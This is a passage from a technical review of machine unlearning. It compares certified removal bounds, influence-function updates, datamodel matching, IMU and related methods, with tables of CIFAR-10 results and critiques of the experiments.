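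One reason is that examples need different amounts of unlearning, but a method usually stops at the same moment for all of them. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on random strings, then unlearned the strings by further training on the retain set. The strings were hardest to detect after two epochs of unlearning. By the tenth, they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because their losses had become unnaturally high. In another experiment, they stopped unlearning each string once its loss matched that of models that had never seen it. Its loss often kept rising as the model unlearned the others, and the test used to detect the strings was still right more than 75% of the time.

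Average scores can even hide a failure that affects nearly every example. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each unlearning method many times on random CIFAR-10 forget sets and compared the distribution of the model's confidence on each image with the distribution after retraining. They measured the difference as non-overlap, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they are completely separate.

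| Method | ToW | Average non-overlap | Accuracy of RULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.95 | 0.90 | 92% |
| RUM | 0.94 | 0.78 | 85% |
| SCRUB | 0.92 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.86 | 0.40 | 65% |

A conventional membership test was right only 52% of the time for SalUn. ToW doesn't detect the problem because it uses accuracy, which depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If retrained models give an image's true class a probability of 0.99 and unlearned models give it 0.6, both classify it correctly, but a test that compares the probability with what each kind of model typically gives can easily tell them apart. Influence unlearning had the worst ToW score of these four methods, yet RULI had the least success against it.

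Xiao and colleagues propose SALA, a method that adds a separate target for each image. It moves the confidence on a forgotten image towards the values found in models trained without that image, and the confidence on a retained image towards the values found in models trained with it. Combined with SalUn, SALA cut the average non-overlap to 0.14 and RULI's accuracy to 52%. Finding the targets required 64 extra models on CIFAR-10. A version that needs less compute estimates the targets during a single, specially arranged training run, and gave a non-overlap of 0.25 and a RULI accuracy of 56%. Both checks use the same confidence values that SALA adjusts, so a test based on other evidence, such as the model's predictions for similar images, might still find traces of the deleted images.

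## What happens when influence estimates are used to delete data?

A membership test can find traces of a deleted example, but it can't prove that none remain. Certified removal, which starts from an influence estimate, can provide that proof for convex models such as logistic regression. For deep networks, almost all the evidence comes from comparing updated models with retrained ones.

### Hiding the error of a Newton step

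*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) compares two random procedures, one that trains on all the data and then deletes a point, and one that trains without that point. Deletion is $\varepsilon$-certified if no set of models is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. For $\varepsilon=1$, that factor is about 2.7. A looser version allows the probability to exceed this bound by a small amount $\delta$.

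Bringing the parameters close to those of the retrained model does not meet this standard. Guo and colleagues describe a linear regression in which each training point has a feature that no other point uses. Training without a point leaves the weight on its feature at zero. If a deletion method shrinks that weight to 0.001, the predictions are nearly right, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the point was in the data.

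Their method begins with a Newton step, which is exact for linear regression. In logistic regression the step ends near the new minimum, so the gradient of the loss on the retained data is small but not zero, and this leftover gradient could reveal something about the deleted point. Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most

$$\gamma(n-1)\|s\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}.$$

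Here $s$ is the Newton step, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\gamma$ bounds how quickly the curvature can change. $C$ is the largest possible gradient of a single example, and $\lambda$ now means the strength of the penalty on large parameters instead of the damping.

Training adds noise before any deletion request, as a random linear term $b^\top\theta$ in the loss that shifts the gradient by $b$ everywhere. If a later deletion leaves a gradient of $u$ instead of zero, the model is the exact minimum of the loss with noise $b-u$ instead of $b$. When these two values are almost equally likely, an observer can't reliably tell an imperfect deletion from exact retraining. With Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the standard deviation must be about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover gradient.

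Errors accumulate over successive deletions, and the noise level limits how much total error can be masked. The algorithm adds up the bounds on these errors and retrains the model from scratch when the total exceeds that limit.

Guo and colleagues tested their deletion method on a million images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They trained linear classifiers on features from a network that other researchers had trained on public data. A model that supported more than 10,000 deletions before retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. The guarantee covers only the linear classifier, so this approach works if nobody can ask to delete the data used to train the feature network.

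When the feature network also needs protection, developers can train it with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training to hide any single record. On photographs of house numbers, with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.1, a feature network trained this way and followed by a linear layer that supports data removal reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

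### Paying for the worst point

The right-hand side of the bound is the same for every point because it covers the worst case. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, it simplifies to $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. With about 10,000 examples, this is about 1 for a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.01 and about 100 for a penalty of 0.001. The left-hand side grows with the square of the distance that deleting the point moves the parameters.

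Suppose a typical deletion uses 1 unit of the budget, and the most influential point moves the parameters ten times as far. Deleting that point uses 100 units, because the amount used grows with the square of the step. A budget of 1,000 units covers 1,000 typical deletions if the method uses each point's actual step, but only ten if it assumes the worst case every time. Guo and colleagues found such a gap for a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, where the worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude higher than the bounds computed from the actual steps. The digits with the largest steps had odd shapes, and those with the smallest looked like textbook examples. Even the bounds from the actual steps were far above the true leftover gradients, so the method still retrains more often than it needs to.

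Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh (2021) add the noise after the Newton step instead. They also study deletion capacity, the number of points a method can delete before accuracy suffers. A differentially private model already contains enough noise to hide any $m$ points, so deleting them requires no update, but that noise must cover the whole removal effect, whose bound is proportional to $m/n$. Noise added after a Newton step has to cover only the remaining error, whose bound is proportional to $(m/n)^2$.

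In a model with $d$ parameters, the length of the noise vector grows with $\sqrt d$. Keeping it below a fixed level limits $m$ to a multiple of $n/\sqrt d$ for differential privacy and a multiple of $n/d^{1/4}$ for the Newton step. With 10,000 parameters, these limits are a hundredth and a tenth of the data, ignoring constants. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the gap between Sekhari and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for the private methods.

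The constants can cancel this advantage, because the error bound for the Newton step grows with the inverse cube of the penalty. Halving the penalty therefore multiplies the noise by eight, and the penalties that give the best accuracy are often very small.

### Noise that fits the retained data

The usual calculation sizes the noise by global sensitivity, the largest change that adding or removing $m$ points can cause in any possible dataset, not just the one in use. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) replaces this with retain sensitivity, the most that any $m$ additional points could have changed the result given the actual retain set.

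The median is a simple example. Suppose values can range from 0 to 1,000, and the retained values are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. Including the deleted value, whatever it was, moves the median by at most 0.5. In the worst dataset of the same size, 0, 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, adding another 1,000 moves the median from 0 to 500. Noise sized for that dataset is 1,000 times as large as necessary for the actual values.

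Differential privacy can't reduce noise this way. It must hide which of two neighbouring datasets produced a model, and a noise level that depends on the dataset could reveal which one. Unlearning compares a deletion with retraining on the same retain set, so both procedures can compute the same noise level from that set.

The same argument explains why a method can't use less noise for a point with little influence. Retraining has no access to the deleted point, so it couldn't choose a matching noise level, and the difference might reveal the point. Retain sensitivity therefore still accounts for the most disruptive point that anyone could have added to the retain set. An ordinary deletion gets as much noise as that worst case requires, but the worst case is milder when the retained data determine the model well.

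For the Newton step, Heinzler and colleagues replace the curvature guaranteed by the penalty alone with the curvature of the loss on the retained data. If the retained data raise the curvature tenfold, the required noise falls by a factor of 1,000. They tested logistic regression on MNIST, compressed to between 15 and 50 dimensions. Noise based on global sensitivity left the classifier close to random guessing when the penalty was small. Noise based on retain sensitivity gave accuracy close to that of exact retraining, with the same certificate.

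This requires access to the whole retain set at the time of deletion, and Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the necessary curvature efficiently. They also warn that the certificate protects only the deleted records. Because the noise depends on the retained data, it is not guaranteed to hide the people whose records stay. Someone with the models from before and after a deletion may also be able to recover records by comparing them.

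### When parameters are as numerous as examples

Many earlier proofs require the curvature of the loss on each example to stay between two fixed positive bounds. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these requirements conflict when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples. In linear regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, keeping the curvature below a fixed upper bound requires inputs of bounded length. The only curvature then guaranteed for each example is its share of the penalty, $2\lambda/n$, which shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If a formula for the noise divides by this curvature, the noise grows without limit.

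Pandey and colleagues drop the requirements and prove that one Newton step with Gaussian noise still gives both privacy and accuracy for a class of regularized linear models that includes logistic regression. The only previous analysis of this setting had concluded that deleting even a single point takes at least two steps. Pandey and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how certification is defined. Under their definition, telling an unlearned model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. f-INE uses the same scale for influence.

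The definition determines the kind of noise. To certify deletion without the allowance $\delta$, Guo and colleagues use noise whose average length is proportional to $d$, while the length of Gaussian noise is proportional to $\sqrt d$. For 10,000 parameters and the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ used above, the noise without the allowance is more than twenty times as long. An extra Newton step shrinks the error enough that even this much noise does little harm.

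Pandey and colleagues' result also covers groups of points, provided the group size grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With a million examples, $n^{1/4}$ is about 32, so the theorem covers only very small deletion requests.

### Direct updates in deep networks

Certificates for non-convex models exist, but they can require a lot of noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) compares the noise formulas of several certified methods. The formula for the convex Newton step divides by the number of training examples, so the noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but the formula for a Newton step adapted to non-convex models lacks this division.

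Other researchers have applied influence updates to networks without a certificate. An early example is *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* by Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), which appeared at a security conference in 2023. They wanted to correct parts of examples, such as a home address that appears in thousands of posts, without deleting the posts. The main alternative was sharding, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those a request affects. With 20 parts, a request that touches 150 examples is likely to affect all of them, so sharding would save no retraining.

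If $Z$ contains the original examples and $\tilde Z$ the corrected ones, their simpler update changes the parameters by

$$-\tau\Big(\sum_{\tilde z\in\tilde Z}\nabla L(\tilde z,\hat\theta)-\sum_{z\in Z}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\Big).$$

When $\tilde Z$ is empty, this is gradient ascent on the forget set. The step size is $\tau$, which Warnecke and colleagues call the unlearning rate. If $\tau$ is too small, the information stays in the model, and if it is too large, the step damages the model. They suggest tuning $\tau$ with a measure of success, such as a test of how strongly a language model has memorized a particular sequence, so the deletion can be only as reliable as that measure.

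The second-order update replaces the step size $\tau$ with the inverse Hessian, so there is no step size to choose as long as the loss is strictly convex. In a deep network, the Hessian may have no inverse. Damping can make it invertible, but the damping strength affects the length of the step and has to be chosen.

For a language model with 3.3 million parameters, Warnecke and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian with Koh and Liang's iterative method and computed the update in less than 30 seconds. They prove certified unlearning for strongly convex losses. They state that similar guarantees are not possible for deep networks, where their evidence that the updates work is empirical.

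### A controlled test of influence-derived perturbations

Developers could change the training images, rather than the parameters directly, so that ordinary training moves the model in the desired direction. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues published a controlled study of this idea. They adapted Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL), a 2023 method that uses influence functions to alter images and labels in ways meant to improve accuracy. Their version first estimates the parameter change that would remove the forget set's influence, then looks for small pixel changes whose effect on the next training step resembles that change.

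They tested three possible uses:

- **Direct deletion:** the altered images should make the model forget by themselves.
- **Preserving accuracy:** another method does the forgetting, and altered images from the retain set protect the model's other abilities.
- **Warm start:** the alterations give AMUN, an existing unlearning method, a better starting point. AMUN trains the model on slightly changed copies of the forgotten images with deliberately wrong labels.

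Wu and colleagues compared each use of influence estimates with a simpler alternative and decided in advance what would count as success. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deleted 5,000 random images, and repeated the experiment with three seeds, each with its own exactly retrained model. The table shows detailed results for direct deletion with one seed. The average gap combines differences from the retrained model in accuracy and on a membership test.

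| | Retrained | SalUn | AMUN | Best DPL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten images | 94.58% | 99.04% | 99.72% | 100.00% |
| Test accuracy | 94.39% | 94.27% | 93.47% | 94.53% |
| Membership test score | 12.38 | 10.04 | 2.92 | 0.48 |
| Average gap | 0 | 1.745 | 3.935 | 4.366 |

The retrained model misclassifies about 270 of the 5,000 forgotten images, while the DPL model misclassifies none, even though Wu and colleagues picked it as the best of many DPL settings. Stronger alterations raised the loss on the forgotten images relative to the retained ones but substantially reduced test accuracy. Direct deletion failed in all three seeds.

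DPL met the conditions for preserving accuracy in one of three seeds. In another, it raised test accuracy by 1.37 percentage points compared with using ordinary retained images, but moved the membership score further from the retrained model's. This result would look like an improvement in a study that reported only accuracy. As a warm start, DPL never beat both of the simpler starting points, and computing the direction made the procedure about 30% to 35% slower than the faster of the two.

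Before these comparisons, Wu and colleagues checked the code and found two errors. First, the program computed each pixel direction on a randomly cropped, possibly mirrored and rescaled copy of the image but applied the direction to the original, so a change meant for the left side of a picture could end up on the right. Second, the intended label changes were so small that 32-bit arithmetic left the labels unchanged. Any effect of the label changes in earlier runs must therefore have come from the accompanying training. Wu and colleagues corrected the image directions and stopped using the label changes, so these errors do not explain DPL's failures.

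Another mismatch affected a check on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The evaluation code scaled images differently than in training, which lowered the original model's accuracy from 57.59% to 12.28%. Wu and colleagues treat the direct deletion result on this dataset as inconclusive.

The study does not show that influence-based deletion fails in general. DPL changes only the pixels, and small changes to the images may be unable to produce the parameter change that deletion requires. The estimate of that parameter change was also poor. The iterative solver's residual, which measures how much of the equation remains unsolved, starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the solution. It was still 0.985 after the 20 iterations used in the experiments and 0.980 after 80. The pixel directions from 20 and 80 iterations had a cosine similarity of only 0.219, where 1 means the same direction. The experiments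 are therefore evidence against the direction that the code computes, and a converged solution might do better. They also tested only random deletion.

### Networks that behave like linear models

Influence updates can match retraining closely when a network stays nearly linear in its parameters. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) replaces a network with an approximation around its starting parameters. The approximation is linear in the parameters, though its predictions can still be complicated functions of the image. With a convex loss and a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters, training has a single minimum, so warm and cold starts lead to the same model.

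The penalty also fixes the earlier example with two parameters, where the influence function missed the whole effect of a deleted point because the point's gradient was zero. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the second parameter settles at about 0.99 instead of 1, and the deleted point has a gradient of −0.0099. The curvature left after deletion is 0.01, so a Newton step changes the parameter by −0.99, to zero, which is also the value retraining would give. Dividing by the full curvature of 1.01 would change it by only −0.01. Sun and Valaee use the curvature of the retained data, so their update is a Newton step.

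Their main contribution is a way to do this step with less computation. In a linear model with such a penalty, deletion always changes the parameters by some combination of the training examples' gradients. The method solves for the coefficients, with one unknown for each output of each example, and converts them back into parameters. The coefficients of the deleted examples are known in advance, so larger deletions leave fewer unknowns. One of their test networks has about 2.9 million parameters and ten outputs, and they trained it on 2,000 MNIST images, so there are at most 20,000 unknowns instead of 2.9 million.

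Sun and Valaee deleted 10% to 90% of this network's training data, and the same percentages of one class from the training data of a convolutional network trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Both networks were linearized. The updated models stayed close to the retrained ones in parameters and in accuracy on the deleted data. The original calculation gave similar results but usually took longer, so the close match comes from the linear model, and the new representation mainly saves time.

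The method works on ordinary networks only if they stay close to their starting point. A strong penalty keeps them close but lowers test accuracy. When Sun and Valaee weakened the penalty on an ordinary network that distinguished 3s from 8s, the results of both calculations moved further from the retrained model. They suggest that fine-tuned models may stay close enough, but did not test any.

Dataset size also limits the method, because it stores a matrix with a row and a column for each output of each example. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, the matrix would have 360 billion entries and take up more than a terabyte in 32-bit arithmetic.

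### Predicting outputs and training towards them

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) predicts a retrained model's outputs, rather than its parameters, and then fine-tunes the existing model to match them. The predicted outputs give each example its own target. Because gradient ascent has no such targets, it can raise the loss on a forgotten image well past the retrained model's value, which the paper calls the "missing targets" problem.

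They first tested the fine-tuning with perfect targets, the outputs of a model they actually retrained. Each round used the forget set and a sample of the retain set, and minimized the squared difference between the model's outputs and the targets. A retain-set sample equal to about 4% of the training data was enough for the model to match the retrained one on most other images too. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining from scratch needed more than 60% to match the retrained model equally well on the forget set.

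Target matching must include the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues deleted five points from a linear regression with 400 parameters and 100 examples. Less than 0.01% of the parameter change that retraining required lay in directions the retained examples could affect, so matching the targets on those examples alone made almost no progress. Ordinary gradient descent on the retain set moved the parameters in the other directions only because of the penalty on large parameters.

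In practice nobody has the retrained model's outputs, so the full method, called datamodel matching, has to predict them:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data and record their outputs for a given image.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which training examples were in the subset. The coefficient $\beta_i$ estimates how much example $i$ adds to the output.
3. When a deletion request arrives, subtract the coefficients of the forget set from the current model's output. The result is the target for that image.
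4. Fine-tune the model towards the targets on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

If the current output for an image is 3.0, and the forget set contains that image with a coefficient of 1.5 and a similar one with 0.8, the target is 0.7.

Like summed influence functions, this prediction adds up the effects of single examples, but it can be more accurate for duplicates because it is fitted to many subsets. In the regression with two copies of the far point, suppose researchers refit the line on many subsets that always contain the near points and contain each copy half the time, independently. Removing a copy lowers the slope by 0.089 if the other copy is present and by 0.8 if it is absent, so the fitted coefficient is the average, 0.444. Subtracting both coefficients lowers the slope by 0.889, which is the true joint effect, whereas summed influence functions predicted 0.099. But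 the formula overestimates the effect of deleting only one copy, predicting 0.444 instead of 0.089.

Georgiev and colleagues also tried using only each example's memorization score. This worked as well as the full set of coefficients when the forget set was random, but much worse when it consisted of related images, because it left out the effects that the deleted images had on one another.

Datamodel matching was tested on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, the evaluation compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, and it covered the poorly matched images as well as the average. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining and beat all the earlier methods tested, several of which often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. It was also less sensitive to when training stopped. With SCRUB, the outputs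 for many images moved past their targets as unlearning continued, which rarely happened with fine-tuning towards known targets.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to estimate the coefficients. Georgiev and colleagues used between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, and they left this step out of their comparisons because it is done only once. If each of those models took as long to train as a full retraining, and each request then saved 95% of that time, the method would break even after about 1,050 requests with 1,000 models and about 42,000 requests with 40,000. Models trained on subsets take less time, which would lower these numbers. But the experiments covered only single requests, and after many updates the model may have changed so much that the coefficients need to be estimated again.

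A version that takes its coefficients from TRAK, which approximates an influence function, used a thousandth of the compute. Its targets were less accurate, but it still clearly outperformed the earlier unlearning methods. This is some of the best evidence that imperfect influence estimates can support deletion in a deep network. The method uses the estimates to set the targets and ordinary training to find the parameters, so it doesn't depend on one large parameter update in an uncertain direction.

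Even with better coefficients, the match was worst for a small share of images, especially in the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting to those images. The method also needs separate coefficients for every class output of every image it trains on, so they expect it to require a lot of computation for all of ImageNet or for language models.

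## Should unlearning effort follow influence?

Influence-guided Machine Unlearning (IMU) (Fan et al., 2025, revised April 2026) relies on influence estimates even less than datamodel matching does. It unlearns by gradient ascent on the forget set and uses influence only to weight each point. The weights stay the same if every score is ten times too large, so an error of scale that would ruin a deletion update doesn't affect IMU.

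Fan and colleagues designed IMU for developers who no longer have the retained data. It uses only the forget set, whereas many unlearning methods damage the model and then repair it with further training on the retained data.

### How IMU sets the weights

IMU treats the last layer of a network as a simple classifier and all the earlier layers as a fixed feature extractor. It works in six steps:

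1. Run the forget set through the fixed layers and record each image's features.
2. Compute the curvature of the forget set's loss with respect to the last layer's parameters.
3. Estimate how removing each point would change the average loss on the forget set.
4. Keep only the points whose removal would raise that loss.
5. Take the square root of each remaining score and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
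6. Run gradient ascent on the forget set with these weights, changing only the last layer.

Write $g_i$ for the last-layer gradient of point $i$, $\bar g$ for the average gradient over the forget set, and $H_f$ for the forget set's Hessian. Apart from a constant factor that cancels out, the score and the weight are

$$s_i=\bar g^\top H_f^{-1}g_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\sqrt{s_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{s_j}}.$$

With the features fixed, the loss is convex in the remaining parameters, so negative curvature can't occur. The calculation is also much smaller, because the last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has only 5,130 of the network's about 11 million parameters. Fan and colleagues simplify it further by using a diagonal approximation of the Hessian and computing the weights only once. In their 2025 experiments on deleting a class, recomputing the weights every epoch took 268 seconds instead of 76 and barely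 changed the results.

The forget set's Hessian is an odd choice for estimating the effect of removing data. Because IMU has no access to the rest of the curvature, it uses only the part that a Newton step would subtract.

The square root keeps a few extreme scores from dominating. Suppose three points have scores of 100, 1 and 0.01. Without the square root, they would get about 99%, 1% and 0.01% of the weight. With it, they get about 90%, 9% and 0.9%. The square root also limits the damage if the score of 100 is an error.

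Even so, the weights amplify an imbalance already present in gradient ascent, where each point changes the parameters in proportion to its gradient. Suppose two gradients point in the same direction, but one is 64 times as long. In uniform gradient ascent, the point with the longer gradient contributes 64 times as much to the update. Its score is also 64 times as large, which makes its weight 8 times as large, so in IMU it initially contributes 512 times as much. A memorized image that the network fits almost perfectly has a short gradient and therefore gets little weight, even if retraining without it would completely change the network's prediction for it.

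### Deleting a class

Fan and colleagues deleted each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18. The table gives the average test accuracy reported in the two versions of their paper. Influence unlearning, Jia and colleagues' method, changes the parameters directly and has access to the retained data.

| | 2025 version | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.41% | 94.41% |
| IMU | 91.67% | 93.38% |
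| Influence unlearning | 79.33% | 90.24% |
| Uniform gradient ascent | 72.43% | 72.43% |

IMU came closest to retraining in both versions, but the influence-unlearning baseline gained 11 points between them, cutting IMU's lead over it from about 12 points to 3. The size of the lead evidently depends a lot on how the experimenters set up the baseline.

In the 2025 experiments, IMU reduced accuracy on the deleted class to 0.00% using only the highest-scoring 5% of its images (250 images). Test accuracy was 93.78%, compared with 91.22% when IMU used the whole class. Using 80%, 60% or 40% of the images made almost no difference, so the benefit appeared only with the smallest selections.

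These results look like strong evidence for influence weights, but deleting a class takes very little information about individual images. A developer could simply block the class's output in the last layer so that the model never predicts it. Accuracy on that class would fall to zero. The model would still get every other test image right that it got right before, and it might correct some that it had mistaken for the deleted class. Averaged over the ten classes, test accuracy would be at least the original model's 94.43%, which is higher than IMU's. (The test figures must leave out the deleted class, because otherwise a retrained model could not exceed 90%.)

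The top 250 images may be enough because almost any 250 pictures of trucks can be used to identify the output to suppress. Unlearning with a random 5% of each class would test this explanation, but the 2025 experiment doesn't include that comparison.

Blocking an output and IMU both leave intact everything the earlier layers learned from the deleted images. Someone with access to the parameters could probably restore the class by training a new last layer on a few pictures of trucks. Fan and colleagues list the frozen layers among IMU's limitations.

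### Do the exact weights matter?

Fan and colleagues checked the last-layer shortcut by comparing its scores with influence scores for the whole network, and found a rank correlation of 0.992. The shortcut therefore loses little as an approximation of the full influence function. But the comparison doesn't test how well either set of scores predicts the effect of retraining. Full-network estimates often predict it poorly in deep networks, so both sets could be wrong in the same way. The last-layer scores could also miss memorization in the earlier layers, where Feldman and Zhang found most of it.

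Fan and colleagues also replaced the square root with other smoothing functions and got similar results. So the method doesn't depend on one particular formula, but the exact weights may also hardly matter. In an appendix, they compare influence with two simpler ways of setting the weights, by each point's loss and by the length of its gradient. The comparison doesn't include random weights, which would show whether the weights need to carry any information about the points.

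Freezing the earlier layers may explain much of IMU's gain. When Fan and colleagues let IMU change every layer, test accuracy fell to 61.6%, below the 72.4% for uniform gradient ascent, although the two experiments may have used different settings. A fair test of the influence weights would compare IMU with uniform gradient ascent when both update only the last layer and each has its own tuned step size.

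The theoretical argument for IMU has a similar gap. It shows that IMU moves the parameters less than uniform gradient ascent, because no weight is greater than one. But if all the gradients were equally long, giving every point the same small weight would lower the bound on this movement even further. The argument therefore supports taking smaller steps and doesn't favour influence over any other way of choosing the weights.

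### Deleting individual images

The choice of weights should matter more when the forget set is a random sample, because the images then need different amounts of unlearning. Fan and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten runs.

| | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Random labels | IMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten images | 99.47% | 94.33% | 99.04% | 98.90% | 98.64% |
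| Test accuracy | 94.61% | 94.42% | 92.88% | 93.49% | 93.62% |
| Membership inference score | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Of the three unlearning methods in the table, IMU had the accuracies closest to the retrained model's. But on the forgotten images, it closed only about a sixth of the accuracy gap between the original model and the retrained one. The retrained model misclassified about 280 of the 5,000 forgotten images, and IMU misclassified 68. On the membership test, training on random labels came much closer than IMU to the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, IMU closed about a fifth of the accuracy gap on the forgotten images. Its accuracy on them was 93.55%, compared with 75.71% for the retrained model.

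They also deleted half of CIFAR-10, and IMU's accuracy on the forgotten images (72.94%) almost equalled the retrained model's (73.00%). But the retrained model's figure looks doubtful, because that model scored 80.56% on the test set and should be about as accurate on randomly deleted images as on test images. With 25,000 forgotten images and 10,000 test images, a gap of more than seven points is too large to be due to chance.

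The step that discards points also causes a problem for random deletion. Suppose three points in the forget set have a gradient of −0.3 and a fourth has a gradient of 0.5, with a curvature of 1. The average gradient is −0.1, so the first three points each score 0.03 and the fourth scores −0.05. IMU discards the fourth point because removing it would lower the loss on the other three, even though it has the largest estimated effect on its own loss (0.25, compared with 0.09 for each of the others). A mislabelled image can easily be discarded this way, since it pulls the model away from the correct label for similar images. Such images are often highly memorized, so IMU may skip some of the points that most need unlearning.

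This doesn't happen when the forget set is a single class, because all the scores then have the same sign, as Fan and colleagues observe. In their random forget sets, the scores had both signs. More of the points qualified as unlearning went on, but a version that computes the weights only at the start never adds them.

Deleting one person's photographs is closer to a real request. In 2025, Fan and colleagues removed one of 751 people from a network that matches photographs of the same person taken by different cameras. The network's matching score on people it had never seen fell from 68.50 to 55.85 with IMU and to 4.12 with gradient ascent. They don't give a score for a retrained model, but leaving out one person in 751 should hardly affect its ability to match strangers. Most of the nearly 13-point drop with IMU was therefore probably unnecessary damage.

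The developer also has to decide when to stop, because the weights only divide the effort between points. The step size and the number of steps determine how far the model moves. Fan and colleagues searched a thousandfold range of step sizes, and a developer without the retained data would have little to guide such a search.

### Measuring contribution without influence functions

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, also use only the forget set, but they avoid influence functions because these are fragile in deep networks. Their method, MU-Mis, measures how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in an image's pixels. They argue that each training step on an image makes the output more sensitive to that image. In their example, typical sensitivity to training images rose from about 0.0001 before training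 to something on the order of 1,000 afterwards.

Sensitivity increased much more for the correct class's score than for the other classes' scores. MU-Mis therefore trains the model to shrink the difference between these sensitivities on the forgotten images. This method needs no inverse Hessian, and it can detect an image's contribution even when the image's loss gradient is almost zero. Cheng and colleagues report that MU-Mis performs about as well as the best methods that use retained data.

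The link between sensitivity and contribution is only approximate, because the derivation drops several terms, including most of the effects that training images have on one another. A trained model is probably also sensitive to images it has never seen, so the increase during training isn't enough to establish the link. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared how sensitive the original and retrained models were to the forgotten images. They looked at how often sensitivity rose or fell, because they wanted a direction for unlearning, not a target for each image. Like IMU, MU-Mis therefore lacks a stopping point based on what retraining would do to each image.

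### Weights for fairness and robustness

Partial weights make more sense when nobody has asked for their data to be deleted. *Beyond Binary Erasure*, a 2026 conference paper by Qiao, Ding and colleagues, uses unlearning to make models fairer or more robust. It measures unfairness mainly as the difference between two groups' average predicted chances of a favourable outcome, and robustness by the model's loss on inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead it. Earlier methods completely remove the training points that do the most harm by one of these measures, which often lowers accuracy, a problem known as over-unlearning.

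To find out why this happens, Qiao and colleagues removed points one at a time from models trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Some removals that made the model fairer or more robust also raised its test loss. Many other points had almost no effect on fairness or robustness, so deleting them along with the worst ones gains little. About 70% to 75% of the points did some harm, but existing methods typically delete only about 20%.

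A point's effect on test loss is also nearly unrelated to its effect on fairness or robustness. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports results for a linear model trained on Adult, a dataset of census records. The rank correlation between a point's effect on test loss and its effect on fairness was −0.11, and for robustness it was −0.16. A fairness score alone is therefore almost no help in predicting lost accuracy.

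Their solution estimates both effects and chooses a change in weight $\epsilon_i$ for every training point. A value of −1 removes the point, 0 leaves it alone, and a positive value strengthens it. If $a_i$ is the estimated effect of removing point $i$ on unfairness and $u_i$ is its effect on the loss on held-out data, the method solves

$$\min_\epsilon\;-\sum_i\epsilon_i a_i+\lambda\sum_i\epsilon_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\epsilon_i a_i\le\Delta,\quad\sum_i\epsilon_i u_i\ge 0.$$

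The first sum is the estimated reduction in unfairness. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the changes small, because the estimates are linear approximations. $\Delta$ is the model's current unfairness, so the first constraint prevents the correction from creating the opposite bias. The second constraint prevents the estimated loss from rising.

Suppose removing point A would lower unfairness by 3 units but raise the loss by 1, and removing point B would raise both by 1. No combination of complete removals makes the model fairer without raising the loss. With $\lambda=2$, the solution halves the weight of A and increases the weight of B by half. The first change lowers unfairness by 1.5 units and the second by 0.5, and their effects on the loss cancel.

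Qiao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on a convex model, some choice of weights improves both measures to first order. The conditions are that there are enough varied training points to move the parameters in any direction, and that the two measures do not pull the parameters along exactly the same line. The weights have a closed-form formula, so computing them took only 0.03% of the influence-based method's total time.

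The experiments compared hard removal and soft weights with several unlearning algorithms on census, banking, face and text data. For influence updates to a logistic regression on Adult, soft weights gave 28.6% better fairness and 5.6% better accuracy than hard removal. The largest fairness gain in any test was 98.9%. In two cases soft weights gave slightly worse fairness, by 0.7% and 3.4%.

Hard removal targets only fairness or robustness, while the soft method uses partial weights and also constrains the loss, so some of the gain may come from the constraint rather than the partial weights. A useful control would be to completely remove only the points that harm both fairness and accuracy. The setting also favours influence functions, because all the estimates use a convex model or the last layer of a network. On Adult, the correlations between estimated and actual effects were close to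 1.

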